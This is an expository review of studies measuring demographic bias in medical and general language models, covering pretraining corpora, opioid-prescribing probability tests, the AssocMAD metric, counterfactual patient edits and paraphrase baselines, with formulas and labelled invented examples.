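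SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama, the corpus in which Hansen and colleagues counted mentions of diseases. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports that SlimPajama is about 79% web text and 3.8% Wikipedia. FineWeb is filtered web text, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that "man" appears in it much more often than "woman". Maslenkova and colleagues give no such count for HC4, so it is hard to connect their results to how often the text mentions each group.

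They cut both general corpora to 89 billion tokens to match HC4 and trained each model for one pass through its corpus. They also built a separate tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for each corpus. Apart from the tokenizer, models of the same design differed only in their training data.

### Sentiment on BOLD

The first test used BOLD (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". A model continues the sentence, and software rates the result. All the gender prompts are about actors and actresses, so that a difference in ratings between men and women does not merely reflect their professions.

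Maslenkova and colleagues used the prompts on gender and race. They used a classifier to label each continuation positive, neutral or negative, then compared the share of each label with its share in the original Wikipedia sentences. In Wikipedia, 4.4% of the sentences about men were negative, compared with 2.9% of those about women. Of the four ethnic groups, Hispanic and Latino Americans had the largest share of negative sentences, at 12.6%.

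The models trained on HC4 generally wrote more neutral text about ethnic groups than Wikipedia does, especially about European Americans. They showed no significant shift for men or women. The FineWeb models tended to be more positive about every ethnic group. Most of the nine models, whatever their training data, were less negative about Hispanic and Latino Americans than Wikipedia was.

The researchers suggest that HC4 may be more balanced in sentiment, but the neutral results could also come from its style. Scientists write in a neutral tone about almost everything, and a corpus of research papers contains few biographies of actors. A model that continues every sentence in the style of a journal article will look neutral even if it has learned nothing about fairness. HC4 is also more uniform than the web. The Llama-3 model trained on it reached a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally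 likely tokens the model is choosing between) of 11.8 on unseen text from the same corpus, while the two trained on general text reached 19.5 and 19.7 on theirs.

The test also compares each group with its own Wikipedia baseline, not with other groups. So a model that reproduced Wikipedia's shares exactly would show no shift for either gender, even though it would write negative sentences about men 1.5 times as often as about women.

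Results on BOLD also depend on the software that rates the text. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, rated continuations by the original GPT-2 with two sentiment tools. The average score for women was 1.03 times that for men with one tool and 0.94 times with the other, so the apparent bias changed direction. Continuation length had an even larger effect on a measure of toxic language, where the ratio of women's scores to men's rose from 1.07 with 10 new tokens to 1.43 with 50.

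### The opioid test

Maslenkova and colleagues chose pain treatment as their medical test, an area where human bias is well documented. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite two decades of US studies in which patients from racial minorities received less pain relief than white patients. But their own audit of 17 current models found no racial or sex difference that was consistent across models.

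The cases came from MedQA, a set of more than 12,000 medical exam questions. The researchers selected questions that mention a patient's pain near the start and cut each one off after the sentence that mentions it. They added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed" and had the model continue. GPT-4o wrote seven versions of each case, each naming a different ethnic group, and a control version named none. The 72 cases produced 576 prompts in total. The researchers used smaller sets for age and gender.

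The researchers did not wait to see which drug the model wrote. They calculated the probability of each of nine opioids, such as morphine and fentanyl, as the next words, and did the same for ten names of other painkillers. For a drug $m$ and a group $v$, they took the median ratio over all cases $i$:

$$R_{m,v} = \text{median}_i \; \frac{P(m \mid \text{case } i \text{ naming group } v)}{P(m \mid \text{case } i \text{ naming no group})}$$

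If $R$ is above 1 and the difference is statistically significant, the drug counts as over-prescribed for that group. If $R$ is below 1 and the difference is significant, it counts as under-prescribed. Nine opioids and seven groups make 63 tests, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 63. The Net Bias Prescription Score is the number of over-prescribed drugs minus the number of under-prescribed ones:

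$$NBPS = M_{over} - M_{under}$$

The score for opioids runs from −9 to 9, and a model can score zero even when the patient's ethnicity affects its results for most of the nine drugs. When a prompt described the patient as Hispanic or Latino, the GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama made four opioids significantly more likely and four less likely, so it scored $4 - 4 = 0$. The Mistral model trained on HC4 also scored zero for Asian patients, but it made only one opioid more likely and one less likely.

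The score also does not measure the size of each change. A drug whose probability rose from 1% to 1.01% in nearly every case would add one point, the same as a drug whose probability rose from 1% to 10%.

### Results by ethnicity, age and gender

These are the opioid scores for three of the seven ethnic groups, worked out from the published counts:

| Training data | Design | American Indian or Alaska Native | Middle Eastern or North African | White |
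|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | GPT-2 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| HC4 | Llama-3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| HC4 | Mistral | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| SlimPajama | GPT-2 | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| SlimPajama | Llama-3 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| SlimPajama | Mistral | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| FineWeb | GPT-2 | −9 | −9 | −7 |
| FineWeb | Llama-3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| FineWeb | Mistral | −3 | −4 | −1 |

Only one of the nine scores for HC4 is negative, compared with 13 of the 18 for general text. The strongest result came from the Llama-3 model trained on HC4, which made every opioid more likely for Native American patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients. It also made nine of the ten other painkiller names more likely for both groups. The model seems to have associated these groups with painkillers in general, with no sign that it favoured opioids over milder drugs.

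The models trained on general text usually made opioids less likely when the prompt named an ethnicity, especially for Asian, Black and white patients. The GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama scored −7 for both Black and white patients, so only half of this result resembles the undertreatment found among human doctors. The scores all compare a prompt that names a group with one that doesn't, and Maslenkova and colleagues did not measure a sensitivity baseline, so part of the change may come from the extra word. Their published example of the Pacific Islander prompt misspells the name as "pasific", which may have affected the result if the test used the same spelling.

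The gender test shows the same problem more clearly. Its control prompts replaced "woman" or "man" with "person" and ended in "They were prescribed". The GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama gave all nine opioids a higher probability for both women and men than for the "person" in the control prompts, so both sexes counted as "over-prescribed". The most likely reason is that "They were prescribed" is an unusual way to describe a single patient.

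The corpus had a more consistent effect for age. With elderly patients, the HC4 models scored −2, −4 and −2 for opioids, while the six models trained on general text scored between 0 and 5. With children, the HC4 models scored 5, 5 and 3, each higher than the two other models of the same design. The result for the elderly might reflect sound medical advice in the literature, since opioids carry extra risks for frail patients. That doesn't explain the scores for children, because doctors are cautious about giving them opioids too.

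None of these scores shows that a model recommended too much or too little medication. The prompts stop before the examination and test results, so there is no correct prescription to compare with. Models of this size also couldn't be trusted to prescribe anything. When the researchers had the Llama-3 models continue a case of worsening chest pain, the one trained on HC4 wrote that the patient had been given an antibiotic, and the one trained on SlimPajama mentioned a prescription for a heart-lung transplant.

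### How much the corpus explains

The experiment varied the data more cleanly than the studies of MIMIC notes and, unlike them, allows the effect of the corpus to be compared with the effect of the model design. In the opioid scores for Native American patients, design made the bigger difference. Averaged by corpus, the nine models' scores were 4 for HC4, 0 for SlimPajama and −1.3 for FineWeb. Averaged by design, they were −4.3 for GPT-2, 7.7 for Llama-3 and −0.7 for Mistral. Among the models trained on FineWeb, GPT-2 scored −9 and Llama-3 scored 8. The researchers mention differences in how the designs handle attention and normalisation as possible causes, but did not test them.

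Some of the variation may also be chance. There was only one model for each combination of corpus and design, and Yahia and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change some stereotype scores a lot. The significance tests show that a particular model responded to a word consistently across 72 cases, but not that another model trained on the same corpus would respond in the same way.

The result for elderly patients is less likely to be an accident, because HC4 gave the lowest score with all three designs. If the corpus made no difference, a given corpus would score lowest with all three about once in 27 tries. But the researchers tested 13 demographic groups, so one or two patterns like this could easily appear by chance.

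Even where the corpus does matter, it is unclear which of its features are responsible. HC4 and FineWeb differ in subject, style and vocabulary, and probably in how often they mention each group. For instance, papers on opioid addiction among Native Americans could have produced the high scores for that group, but the Llama-3 design also produced high scores when trained on the general corpora.

A narrower change to the data would be easier to interpret. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small BERT-like models on a corpus of about 100 million words. In one version, they followed every sentence containing a gendered word with a copy with the gender reversed. This made the corpus 59% larger, so they trained another model on a version with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. The reversed copies clearly reduced the bias score, while the random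 duplicates reduced it only slightly, so most of the effect came from the gender balance rather than the extra text.

Trhlik and colleagues also offer some evidence that models requiring little compute can stand in for those requiring more. When they applied several methods of reducing bias, the changes in one of their models correlated at 0.98 with those in BERT. But BERT is small by present standards, and the researchers measured stereotypes rather than medical decisions. Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the sensitivity they found to shrink in larger models.

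HC4 may also not have the same effect on a model already trained on other text. The HC4 models were trained on research papers during early pre-training, when stereotype scores rise most. A general model would already have formed its associations from web text, and continuing its pre-training on HC4's medical papers might change them much less.

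## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

Several studies have tested what medical training does to models that had already learned from general text. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, compared four medical models with general models from the same families, using one test of intrinsic bias and one of task bias. (This is a different Zhang from the first author of *Hurtful Words*.)

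| Medical model | Built from | Further training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Continued pre-training on papers from PubMed Central, then merging with the starting model | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
| Meditron | Llama 2 7B | Continued pre-training on PubMed articles | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| Asclepius | Llama 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on published case reports | Llama 2 7B Chat |
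| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning on medical instructions and rankings of answers | Llama 3 8B Instruct |

In the last column, only BioMistral is clearly compared with its own starting model. *BioMistral* (2024) describes several variants, and CLIMB used one that merges the newly trained weights with the old ones, which probably weakens the effect of the medical text. Meditron and Asclepius were built from the plain Llama 2 but are compared with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained further for conversation. OpenBioLLM's comparison may have the same mismatch, since CLIMB gives its starting model only as Llama 3 8B.

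### How AssocMAD works

The test of intrinsic bias uses first names to stand for groups. Zhang and colleagues took the five most popular names for each of eight groups (women and men who are white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) from a New York City dataset of baby names. They gave each model the prompt "[diagnosis] is related to the name:" and calculated the probability of each name as the next words. The association score between a diagnosis $d$ and a group $g$ is the average probability of the names in that group's list $W_g$:

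$$s(d, g) = \frac{1}{|W_g|} \sum_{w \in W_g} p(w \mid d)$$

AssocMAD, named after the mean absolute deviation in statistics, measures how far the groups' scores lie from their mean $\mu_d$, as a fraction of that mean:

$$\text{AssocMAD}_d = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \left| \frac{s(d, g) - \mu_d}{\mu_d} \right|$$

It is zero if all the groups have the same score. With eight groups, its maximum is 1.75, which it reaches when one group's names get all the probability.

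The diagnoses came from ICD-10-CM, the catalogue of codes that US hospitals use. It has 94,739 diagnoses, and the researchers set aside the 3,645 that apply to only one sex. The catalogue has five levels, which group diagnoses into increasingly broad categories. To score a category, the researchers added up the scores of the diagnoses inside it. A model's overall result is its average AssocMAD across the five levels.

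An invented example with four groups and two diagnoses shows how this works:

| Invented name probabilities, per 10,000 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Mean | AssocMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Bronchitis | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Both together | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

For asthma, the white and Black scores each differ from the mean by a third, so AssocMAD is $(1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.17$. Bronchitis has the same AssocMAD, but its differences run in the opposite direction, so the two diseases cancel out in the broader category. If the model had favoured white names for both diseases, the category's AssocMAD would also have been 0.17. So if a model's score is about the same for single diagnoses and broad categories, the model probably favours the same names whatever the disease.

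### AssocMAD before and after medical training

The researchers repeated the test with fewer names per group, starting from the most popular. These are the averages for each pair, with the general model first:

| Pair | Five names per group | Two names | One name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 and BioMistral | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.57 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 Chat and Meditron | 0.77 → 0.20 | 0.55 → 0.26 | 0.76 → 0.35 |
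| Llama 2 Chat and Asclepius | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.95 |

Asclepius looks less biased than Llama 2 Chat with five names per group but more biased with one or two. It is therefore an exception to Zhang and colleagues' claim that their main observations held for every choice of names.

BioMistral's increase of 0.03 is consistent but very small. Three successive versions of the general Mistral model scored 0.29, 0.20 and 0.41, so ordinary revisions of a model can change the score by much more. Versions of a medical model can also differ a lot. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), two 27-billion-weight versions of Google's MedGemma kept the same urgency rating after a demographic edit in 25% and 71% of comparisons.

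OpenBioLLM's increase is larger, and nearly all of it concerns ethnicity. AssocMAD rose from 0.19 to 0.45 for ethnicity alone, but only from 0.17 to 0.19 for sex. However, OpenBioLLM's scores were similar for the broadest categories (0.54) and single diagnoses (0.58), which suggests that it favoured the same groups' names for most diseases. Llama 3's scores were also similar at both levels (0.34 and 0.38). OpenBioLLM may simply have acquired a stronger preference for certain names, in which case its higher score would be poor evidence that it had learned prejudices about illness. *Hurtful Words* adjusted for a model's baseline tendency to predict a word, but AssocMAD does not. Running the same prompt with non-medical terms, such as pieces of furniture, in place of diagnoses would show how much of the score is specific to medicine.

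The results for diagnoses that only one sex can have also suggest that the test detects little medical knowledge. A good model should favour women's names for conditions such as tuberculosis of the cervix. Meditron favoured men's names for 74% of the female-only diagnoses and 74% of the male-only ones. Llama 2 Chat and Asclepius favoured men's names for almost every diagnosis in both groups. OpenBioLLM favoured men's names more often for female-only diagnoses (77%) than for male-only ones (54%). Meditron's low AssocMAD is therefore weak evidence of fairness, because a model whose preference doesn't depend on the diagnosis can also score low.

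### Can the training text explain the changes?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that medical text with incorrect associations made BioMistral and OpenBioLLM worse. They also suggest that Asclepius's score may have fallen less than Meditron's because case reports mention patients' demographics alongside their diagnoses. Both explanations are conjecture, as the researchers did not examine the training text of any of the four models. The second also requires the model to connect "a 54-year-old woman" in the text with "Emma" in the prompt, because published case reports usually give a patient's age and sex but not a name.

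BioMistral and Meditron make it especially hard to credit the data. Both trained on biomedical papers from PubMed collections, yet one scored slightly higher than its comparison model and the other far lower. Some of this could come from differences in the selection of papers or from BioMistral's merging step, but the choice of comparison model is an obvious alternative. If $b$ is the score of the plain Llama 2, which CLIMB did not test, then

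$$\text{Meditron} - \text{Chat} = (\text{Meditron} - b) - (\text{Chat} - b)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the medical training and the second is the effect of the chat training. If plain Llama 2 would have scored 0.20, the medical papers changed nothing, and the whole difference of 0.57 comes from chat training raising the other model's score. If it would have scored 0.77, the whole difference comes from the medical papers. CLIMB's results cannot distinguish between these cases, and the same applies to Asclepius.

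### Changing the patient in 199 hospital cases

To measure task bias, Zhang and colleagues used 199 MIMIC-IV cases, all involving white men whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes). Each model read the admission notes and listed the patient's diagnoses. A program matched each answer to the closest code in the catalogue, and the researchers calculated recall, the share of recorded diagnoses that the model found, averaged over the five levels. They then changed the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance and ran the model again. When they changed the sex, they also changed pronouns and titles such as "Mr".

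| Model | Recall on the original cases (%) | Change if female (points) | Change if Black | Change if on Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 | 23.16 | −3.53 | −0.24 | −0.61 |
| BioMistral | 20.34 | −4.30 | −0.41 | +1.61 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.54 | −0.36 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Meditron | 1.38 | +0.54 | +0.38 | +0.45 |
| Asclepius | 3.35 | −2.14 | −2.09 | +1.54 |
| Llama 3 | 34.25 | −1.05 | −0.61 | −0.28 |
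| OpenBioLLM | 5.15 | −4.90 | −5.11 | +1.09 |

CLIMB concludes that medical models are more sensitive to demographic changes than general ones. When the patient was changed to a woman, OpenBioLLM's recall fell by 95% relative to its original value, while Llama 3's fell by 3%. But OpenBioLLM had originally found only about 5% of the diagnoses, so its recall fell by just 4.9 percentage points. A drop of that size would have been 14% of Llama 3's original recall. Meditron's recall was 39% higher for women, but this was an increase of half a percentage point from 1.4%. No model showed a statistically significant difference in this test.

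Each model's score also changed by oddly similar amounts across groups. OpenBioLLM lost 4.90 points when the patient was changed to a woman, 5.11 when he was changed to Black or to Hispanic, and 5.10 when he was changed to Asian. Asclepius lost between 2.01 and 2.14 points in all four cases, and Meditron gained exactly 0.38 for each of the three ethnic groups. It would be surprising if OpenBioLLM were equally biased against white women, Black men and Asian men, and strongly enough to reduce its recall almost to zero for all of them. A technical cause seems more likely, such as the model failing to produce a usable list when certain words in the prompt change. Without a sensitivity baseline, nobody can tell whether a harmless edit would have had the same effect.

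Some of the drop in recall for women could be justified, since 23.6% of the cases include at least one diagnosis specific to one sex. When a male patient is changed to a woman, a model should stop suggesting prostate disease, but this lowers its recall because the correct answers still describe the original man. The researchers therefore analysed the other cases separately. In those cases, recall fell by 5.00 points for OpenBioLLM and 0.91 for Llama 3, and by 4.23 for BioMistral and 3.93 for Mistral. BioMistral and Mistral are the only pair that clearly matches a medical model with the model it was built from, and between them medical training made a difference of 0.3 points.

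### How lost ability distorts a bias score

A model trained on medicine found only 5% of a patient's diagnoses, while a general model found 34%. Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) found similar losses in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* They compared 12 biomedical models with their starting models on six tasks, including summarising patients' problems, answering questions about long records and assigning diagnosis codes. They report that 11 of the 12 biomedical models did worse on at least one task, and four did worse on every task they were tested on.

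The results for the models in CLIMB vary. Dada and colleagues found that only the merged BioMistral improved on all six tasks, while OpenBioLLM got worse on five. OpenBioLLM's score fell from 74.1 to 44.9 on MedNLI, where the model decides whether a statement follows from a clinical note, and from 58.8 to 26.9 on questions about long records. Meditron scored 2.4 on MedNLI, compared with 29.5 for the plain Llama 2. Guessing among MedNLI's three possible answers would get about a third right, so Meditron probably rarely gave a valid answer. Dada and colleagues also saw biomedical models repeat the same words endlessly, ignore instructions and invent diagnosis codes by counting upwards from the previous one.

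These failures can make a model look more or less biased than it is. If a model repeats the same useless text for every patient, a counterfactual test will find no difference between groups. If it picks at random among five options, it will change its answer 80% of the time after any edit, even one that only adds a comma. If its recall is very low, recall can fall by only a few percentage points, but even a tiny change can be a large percentage of the original value.

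*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gives an example of guessing and instability occurring together. The researchers added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to 150 medical exam questions and compared six models. OpenBioLLM had the lowest accuracy, 55.0%, and the highest rate of changed answers, 59.3%, while the most accurate model, MedGemma 27B, had the lowest rate, 16.0%. The exact rates are doubtful, because the six models' rates average 36% but the paper gives an overall rate of 20.3%. Some of the altered questions also described impossible patients, including a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The researchers did not test Llama 3, so the result does not show that medical training caused the instability.

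Medical training does not always make a model less able. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general counterparts, but *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), a test of critical reading of biomedical papers, mostly found no statistically significant difference between specialised and general models. In *MeditronFO* (2026), researchers fine-tuned six newer models on one medical corpus. All six improved on open-ended health questions, and three also improved clearly on multiple-choice questions. Bias tests comparing these models with their starting models would be much easier to interpret than CLIMB's, because both models in each pair can do the task and all six were fine-tuned on the same data.

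### Near-zero disparity in the obesity vignettes

Medical models looked less biased in another test, although its authors say the opposite. Fayyaz, Poulain and Beheshti (2024), in *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Unfair Patterns in Medical LLMs*, had GPT-4 write short yes/no questions about patients with obesity, based on medical papers. They asked five models the same 243 questions about patients of different genders and ethnicities. Their results include the largest difference between groups in the rate of "yes" answers (demographic parity) and the same difference for questions where "yes" was correct (equal opportunity):

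| Difference between groups | Mistral | BioMistral | Llama 3 | Meditron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, demographic parity | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gender, equal opportunity | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Ethnicity, demographic parity | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ethnicity, equal opportunity | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the paper's figures, BioMistral had smaller differences than Mistral on all four measures, and Meditron's equal-opportunity differences were zero. These results contradict the paper's text, which says that the two medical models did worse than the general ones. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024), concluded more cautiously that medical models were not necessarily better than general ones.

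BioMistral and Meditron could have achieved these results by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Fayyaz and colleagues do not report accuracy or the share of "yes" answers, but they do give ratios as well as differences, and the two together allow a rough estimate. If $a$ is the highest rate of "yes" among the groups, $D$ the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and $r$ the lowest rate divided by the highest, then

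$$a = \frac{D}{1 - r}$$

For Meditron and ethnicity, $D$ is 0.06 and $r$ is 0.93, so $a$ is about 0.86, though with rounding it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for equal numbers of questions whose correct answers were "yes" and "no", so a good model would answer "yes" about half the time. Meditron seems to have done so far more often, at least for one group, and its perfect score on equal opportunity may only mean that it answered "yes" to every question where "yes" was correct.

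Meditron's remaining difference must then come from questions where the correct answer was "no". If these were half of all questions, an overall difference of 0.06 means that the rate at which Meditron wrongly said "yes" differed by about 0.12 between ethnic groups. Equal opportunity does not count these errors, but equalized odds would have.

For BioMistral, the rounding leaves too wide a range to tell much about how it compares with Mistral. Its highest "yes" rate by ethnicity was between 0.56 and 1, and Mistral's was between 0.59 and 0.70. BioMistral may have treated patients more equally than Mistral, or it may have answered "yes" more often for everyone. Publishing the number of "yes" answers for each group would have shown which.

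### Guessing gender from a patient's social history

A newer comparison uses larger models and avoids the problem of unusable answers. For *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) took 958 social histories from a French university hospital. The histories record details such as a patient's job, marital status, smoking and drinking. French marks gender in many words, so the researchers turned each history into a list of neutral entries and gave jobs in both forms, for example "infirmier/infirmière" for a nurse. They then asked models to guess the patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain".

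The size of the bias score is the typical distance from 4. For answers $x_i$ about $N$ patients,

$$\text{score} = \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_i (x_i - 4)^2}$$

with a plus sign if the answers lean towards men overall and a minus sign if they lean towards women. The score can run from −3 to 3, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights scored 1.65. Ngo and colleagues also tested three medical models: OpenBioLLM and Med42, both built from Llama 3 70B, and HuatuoGPT, built from Qwen2.5 72B. They report that the medical models leaned the same way as the general ones but with "a slightly higher degree of bias".

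This suggests that medical training can increase stereotyping, but the comparison has flaws. Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3, which OpenBioLLM and Med42 were built from, so its developer's improvements could account for part of the difference. HuatuoGPT and Qwen2.5 are closer to a proper pair. Each model's scores barely varied across three runs, but chance in training could still explain a slight difference between models.

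The score also measures confidence more than prejudice. A model that answered 7 for the 52% of patients who were men and 1 for the 48% who were women would be right every time and score 3, the same as a model that answered 7 for everybody. A higher score after medical training could mean that the model relies more on stereotypes, that it guesses more accurately, or just that it answers "uncertain" less often.

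Medical models seem less likely than general models to say when they are uncertain. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) told models to abstain from medical questions if they were unsure. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the three medical models, including the smaller OpenBioLLM, had honesty scores of 40 to 42 out of 100, while all ten general models scored above 70. The researchers did not test the models that the medical models were built from.

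*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared medical and general models on 200 real questions from patients, measuring risky wording rather than demographic bias. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM scored 0.20 and 0.26 points higher for overconfidence than the general models, on a severity scale from 0 to 5. Med42, which was trained on clinical instructions without continued pre-training, did not score higher. Doshi suggests that models learn a confident style from biomedical papers.

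Medical text could raise a bias score this way without containing any stereotypes, but the evidence is limited. Doshi compared OpenBioLLM with Phi-3.5-mini, which comes from another model family and has less than half as many weights. Doshi also compared BioMistral with a later version of Mistral than the one it was built from. Three other language models rated the answers, and overconfidence was one of the two categories where their ratings agreed least.

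Ngo and colleagues also found a difference between Med42 and OpenBioLLM. On a sample of 100 patients, Med42 linked jobs with gender more strongly than Llama 3.3 did, and OpenBioLLM linked them less strongly. Because both medical models were built from Llama 3 70B, the researchers suggest that the adaptation data caused the difference. But the two developers also used different training procedures, so the data are only one possible cause.

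## Separating demographic bias from sensitivity to any change of wording

CLIMB left open whether OpenBioLLM reacted to the patient's sex or just to a change in the prompt, because the study had no baseline for the model's sensitivity to rewording. The same problem affects a better-known claim about medical triage. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a patient's gender and style of writing influence language models more than they influence clinicians.

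Gourabathina and colleagues started with 50 summaries of cancer patients written by GPT-4 and 50 questions that people had posted to doctors on Reddit. They left out conditions that only one sex can have. Llama 3 8B then wrote four altered versions of each text. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and one added "colourful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

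To measure stability, the researchers used the mutual information between the answer $a$ to the original text and the answer $b$ to the altered one:

$$MI = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b) \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

The score is high when the first answer predicts the second well. The students scored higher than the models in nearly every comparison, which is the basis for the claim that models are more sensitive.

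However, mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. In a later test, the 8B Llama model answered "yes" to 99% of the questions about resources. A model like that would score only 0.056 even if its answers stayed the same after every edit. A group of students who say "yes" half the time and change a fifth of their answers, equally in both directions, would score 0.19. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how little their answers to a given question varied.

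### Adding a paraphrase baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, objected more generally that the study had no baseline for how often a model's answers change after any rewording. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence in each question instead, it changed 14.1%. A larger version changed 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

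Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make the demographic edit and count the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original text, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the model under test on the original, the demographic edit and the paraphrase.
4. For each case, compare how far the two edits moved the output, then test whether the demographic edit moved it further on average.

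If $x_i$ is the original case, $x_i'$ the demographic edit and $x_i''$ the paraphrase, the comparison in the last step is

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i, x_i') - d(x_i, x_i'')$$

In the simplest version, $d$ is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. It can also be the distance between the model's probabilities, which captures a fall from 95% to 85% "yes" even though the answer stays the same. In simulations, measures of this kind detected real effects far more often than flip rates or mutual information.

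Paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. On the question about managing at home, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% when the share of tokens changed increased from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore hide a real bias.

In this invented example, a hospital swaps the patient's sex in 400 cases and gets the same flip rate from two models:

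| Invented figures for 400 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by the sex swap | 60 (15%) | 60 (15%) |
| Answers changed by the paraphrase | 56 (14%) | 16 (4%) |
| Changed only by the sex swap | 40 | 52 |
| Changed only by the paraphrase | 36 | 8 |
| Difference between the flip rates | 1 point | 11 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

The standard error of the difference is $\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, $b$ is the number in which the answer changed only after the swap, and $c$ is the number in which it changed only after the paraphrase. The apparent bias disappears for Model A, whose difference is less than half its standard error, but remains for Model B, whose difference is almost six times its standard error. Model A is still a poor choice for a hospital because it changes one answer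 in seven when the notes are reworded, but this test gives no evidence that the patient's sex affects its answers.

### What survived in MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues applied the procedure to the same 100 texts with two Llama models. The four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests, of which only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five were for the colourful-language edit on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that changed was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the matching paraphrases. Swapping or removing the patient's gender had no significant effect on any question for either model, and its effect was no larger than that of adding an irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment.

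The control for colourful language is weaker than the one for gender. Of the 200 paraphrases for the gender edits, 196 came within half a percentage point of the intended amount of change. The colourful edits typically changed about half of the tokens, and sometimes several times as many as the original contained, and the paraphrasing model often changed less than intended. Most of the shortfalls were small, so Yang and colleagues doubt that they explain the effect.

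The re-analysis removes most of the support for the claim about gender, but it does not prove that the models treat men and women equally. With only 100 cases, it could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points, and none of the five measures records which gender a change favours. Yang and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison with the medical students.

They left out GPT-4 and Palmyra-Med, which was the only medical model in the original study. Other tests of medical models lack the baseline too. Purkayastha and colleagues found that adding a patient's race and sex changed 16.0% of MedGemma's answers, but they call their method a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention. Yang and colleagues got a similar rate, 14.1%, from paraphrases alone, using a different model but questions from the same collection. Purkayastha and colleagues had run each question ten times,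 so they could at least have reported how often the answers changed without any edit.

To find out whether domain adaptation makes a model more biased, researchers need a baseline for both models in the pair, since the training may make a model more sensitive to wording in general. If $G$ is the flip rate after a demographic edit and $B$ the rate after a paraphrase, the change in demographic sensitivity is

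$$(G_{adapted} - B_{adapted}) - (G_{start} - B_{start})$$

Suppose medical training raised $G$ from 10% to 25% and $B$ from 9% to 24%. A paired comparison of $G$ alone would suggest a large increase in bias, but the formula gives zero because both rates rose by 15 percentage points. The adapted model became less stable, with no sign that it became more sensitive to the patient's group.

### Testing the method where bias was expected

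A test that rejects nearly every finding might be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues asked the Llama models whether the patient was male. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than paraphrasing did.

They then tried a subtler case, the association between gender and occupation. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each job, and had two Qwen3 models choose the person's profession. For each biography they measured the change $\Delta_i$ in the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") after a gender swap, and fitted

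$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

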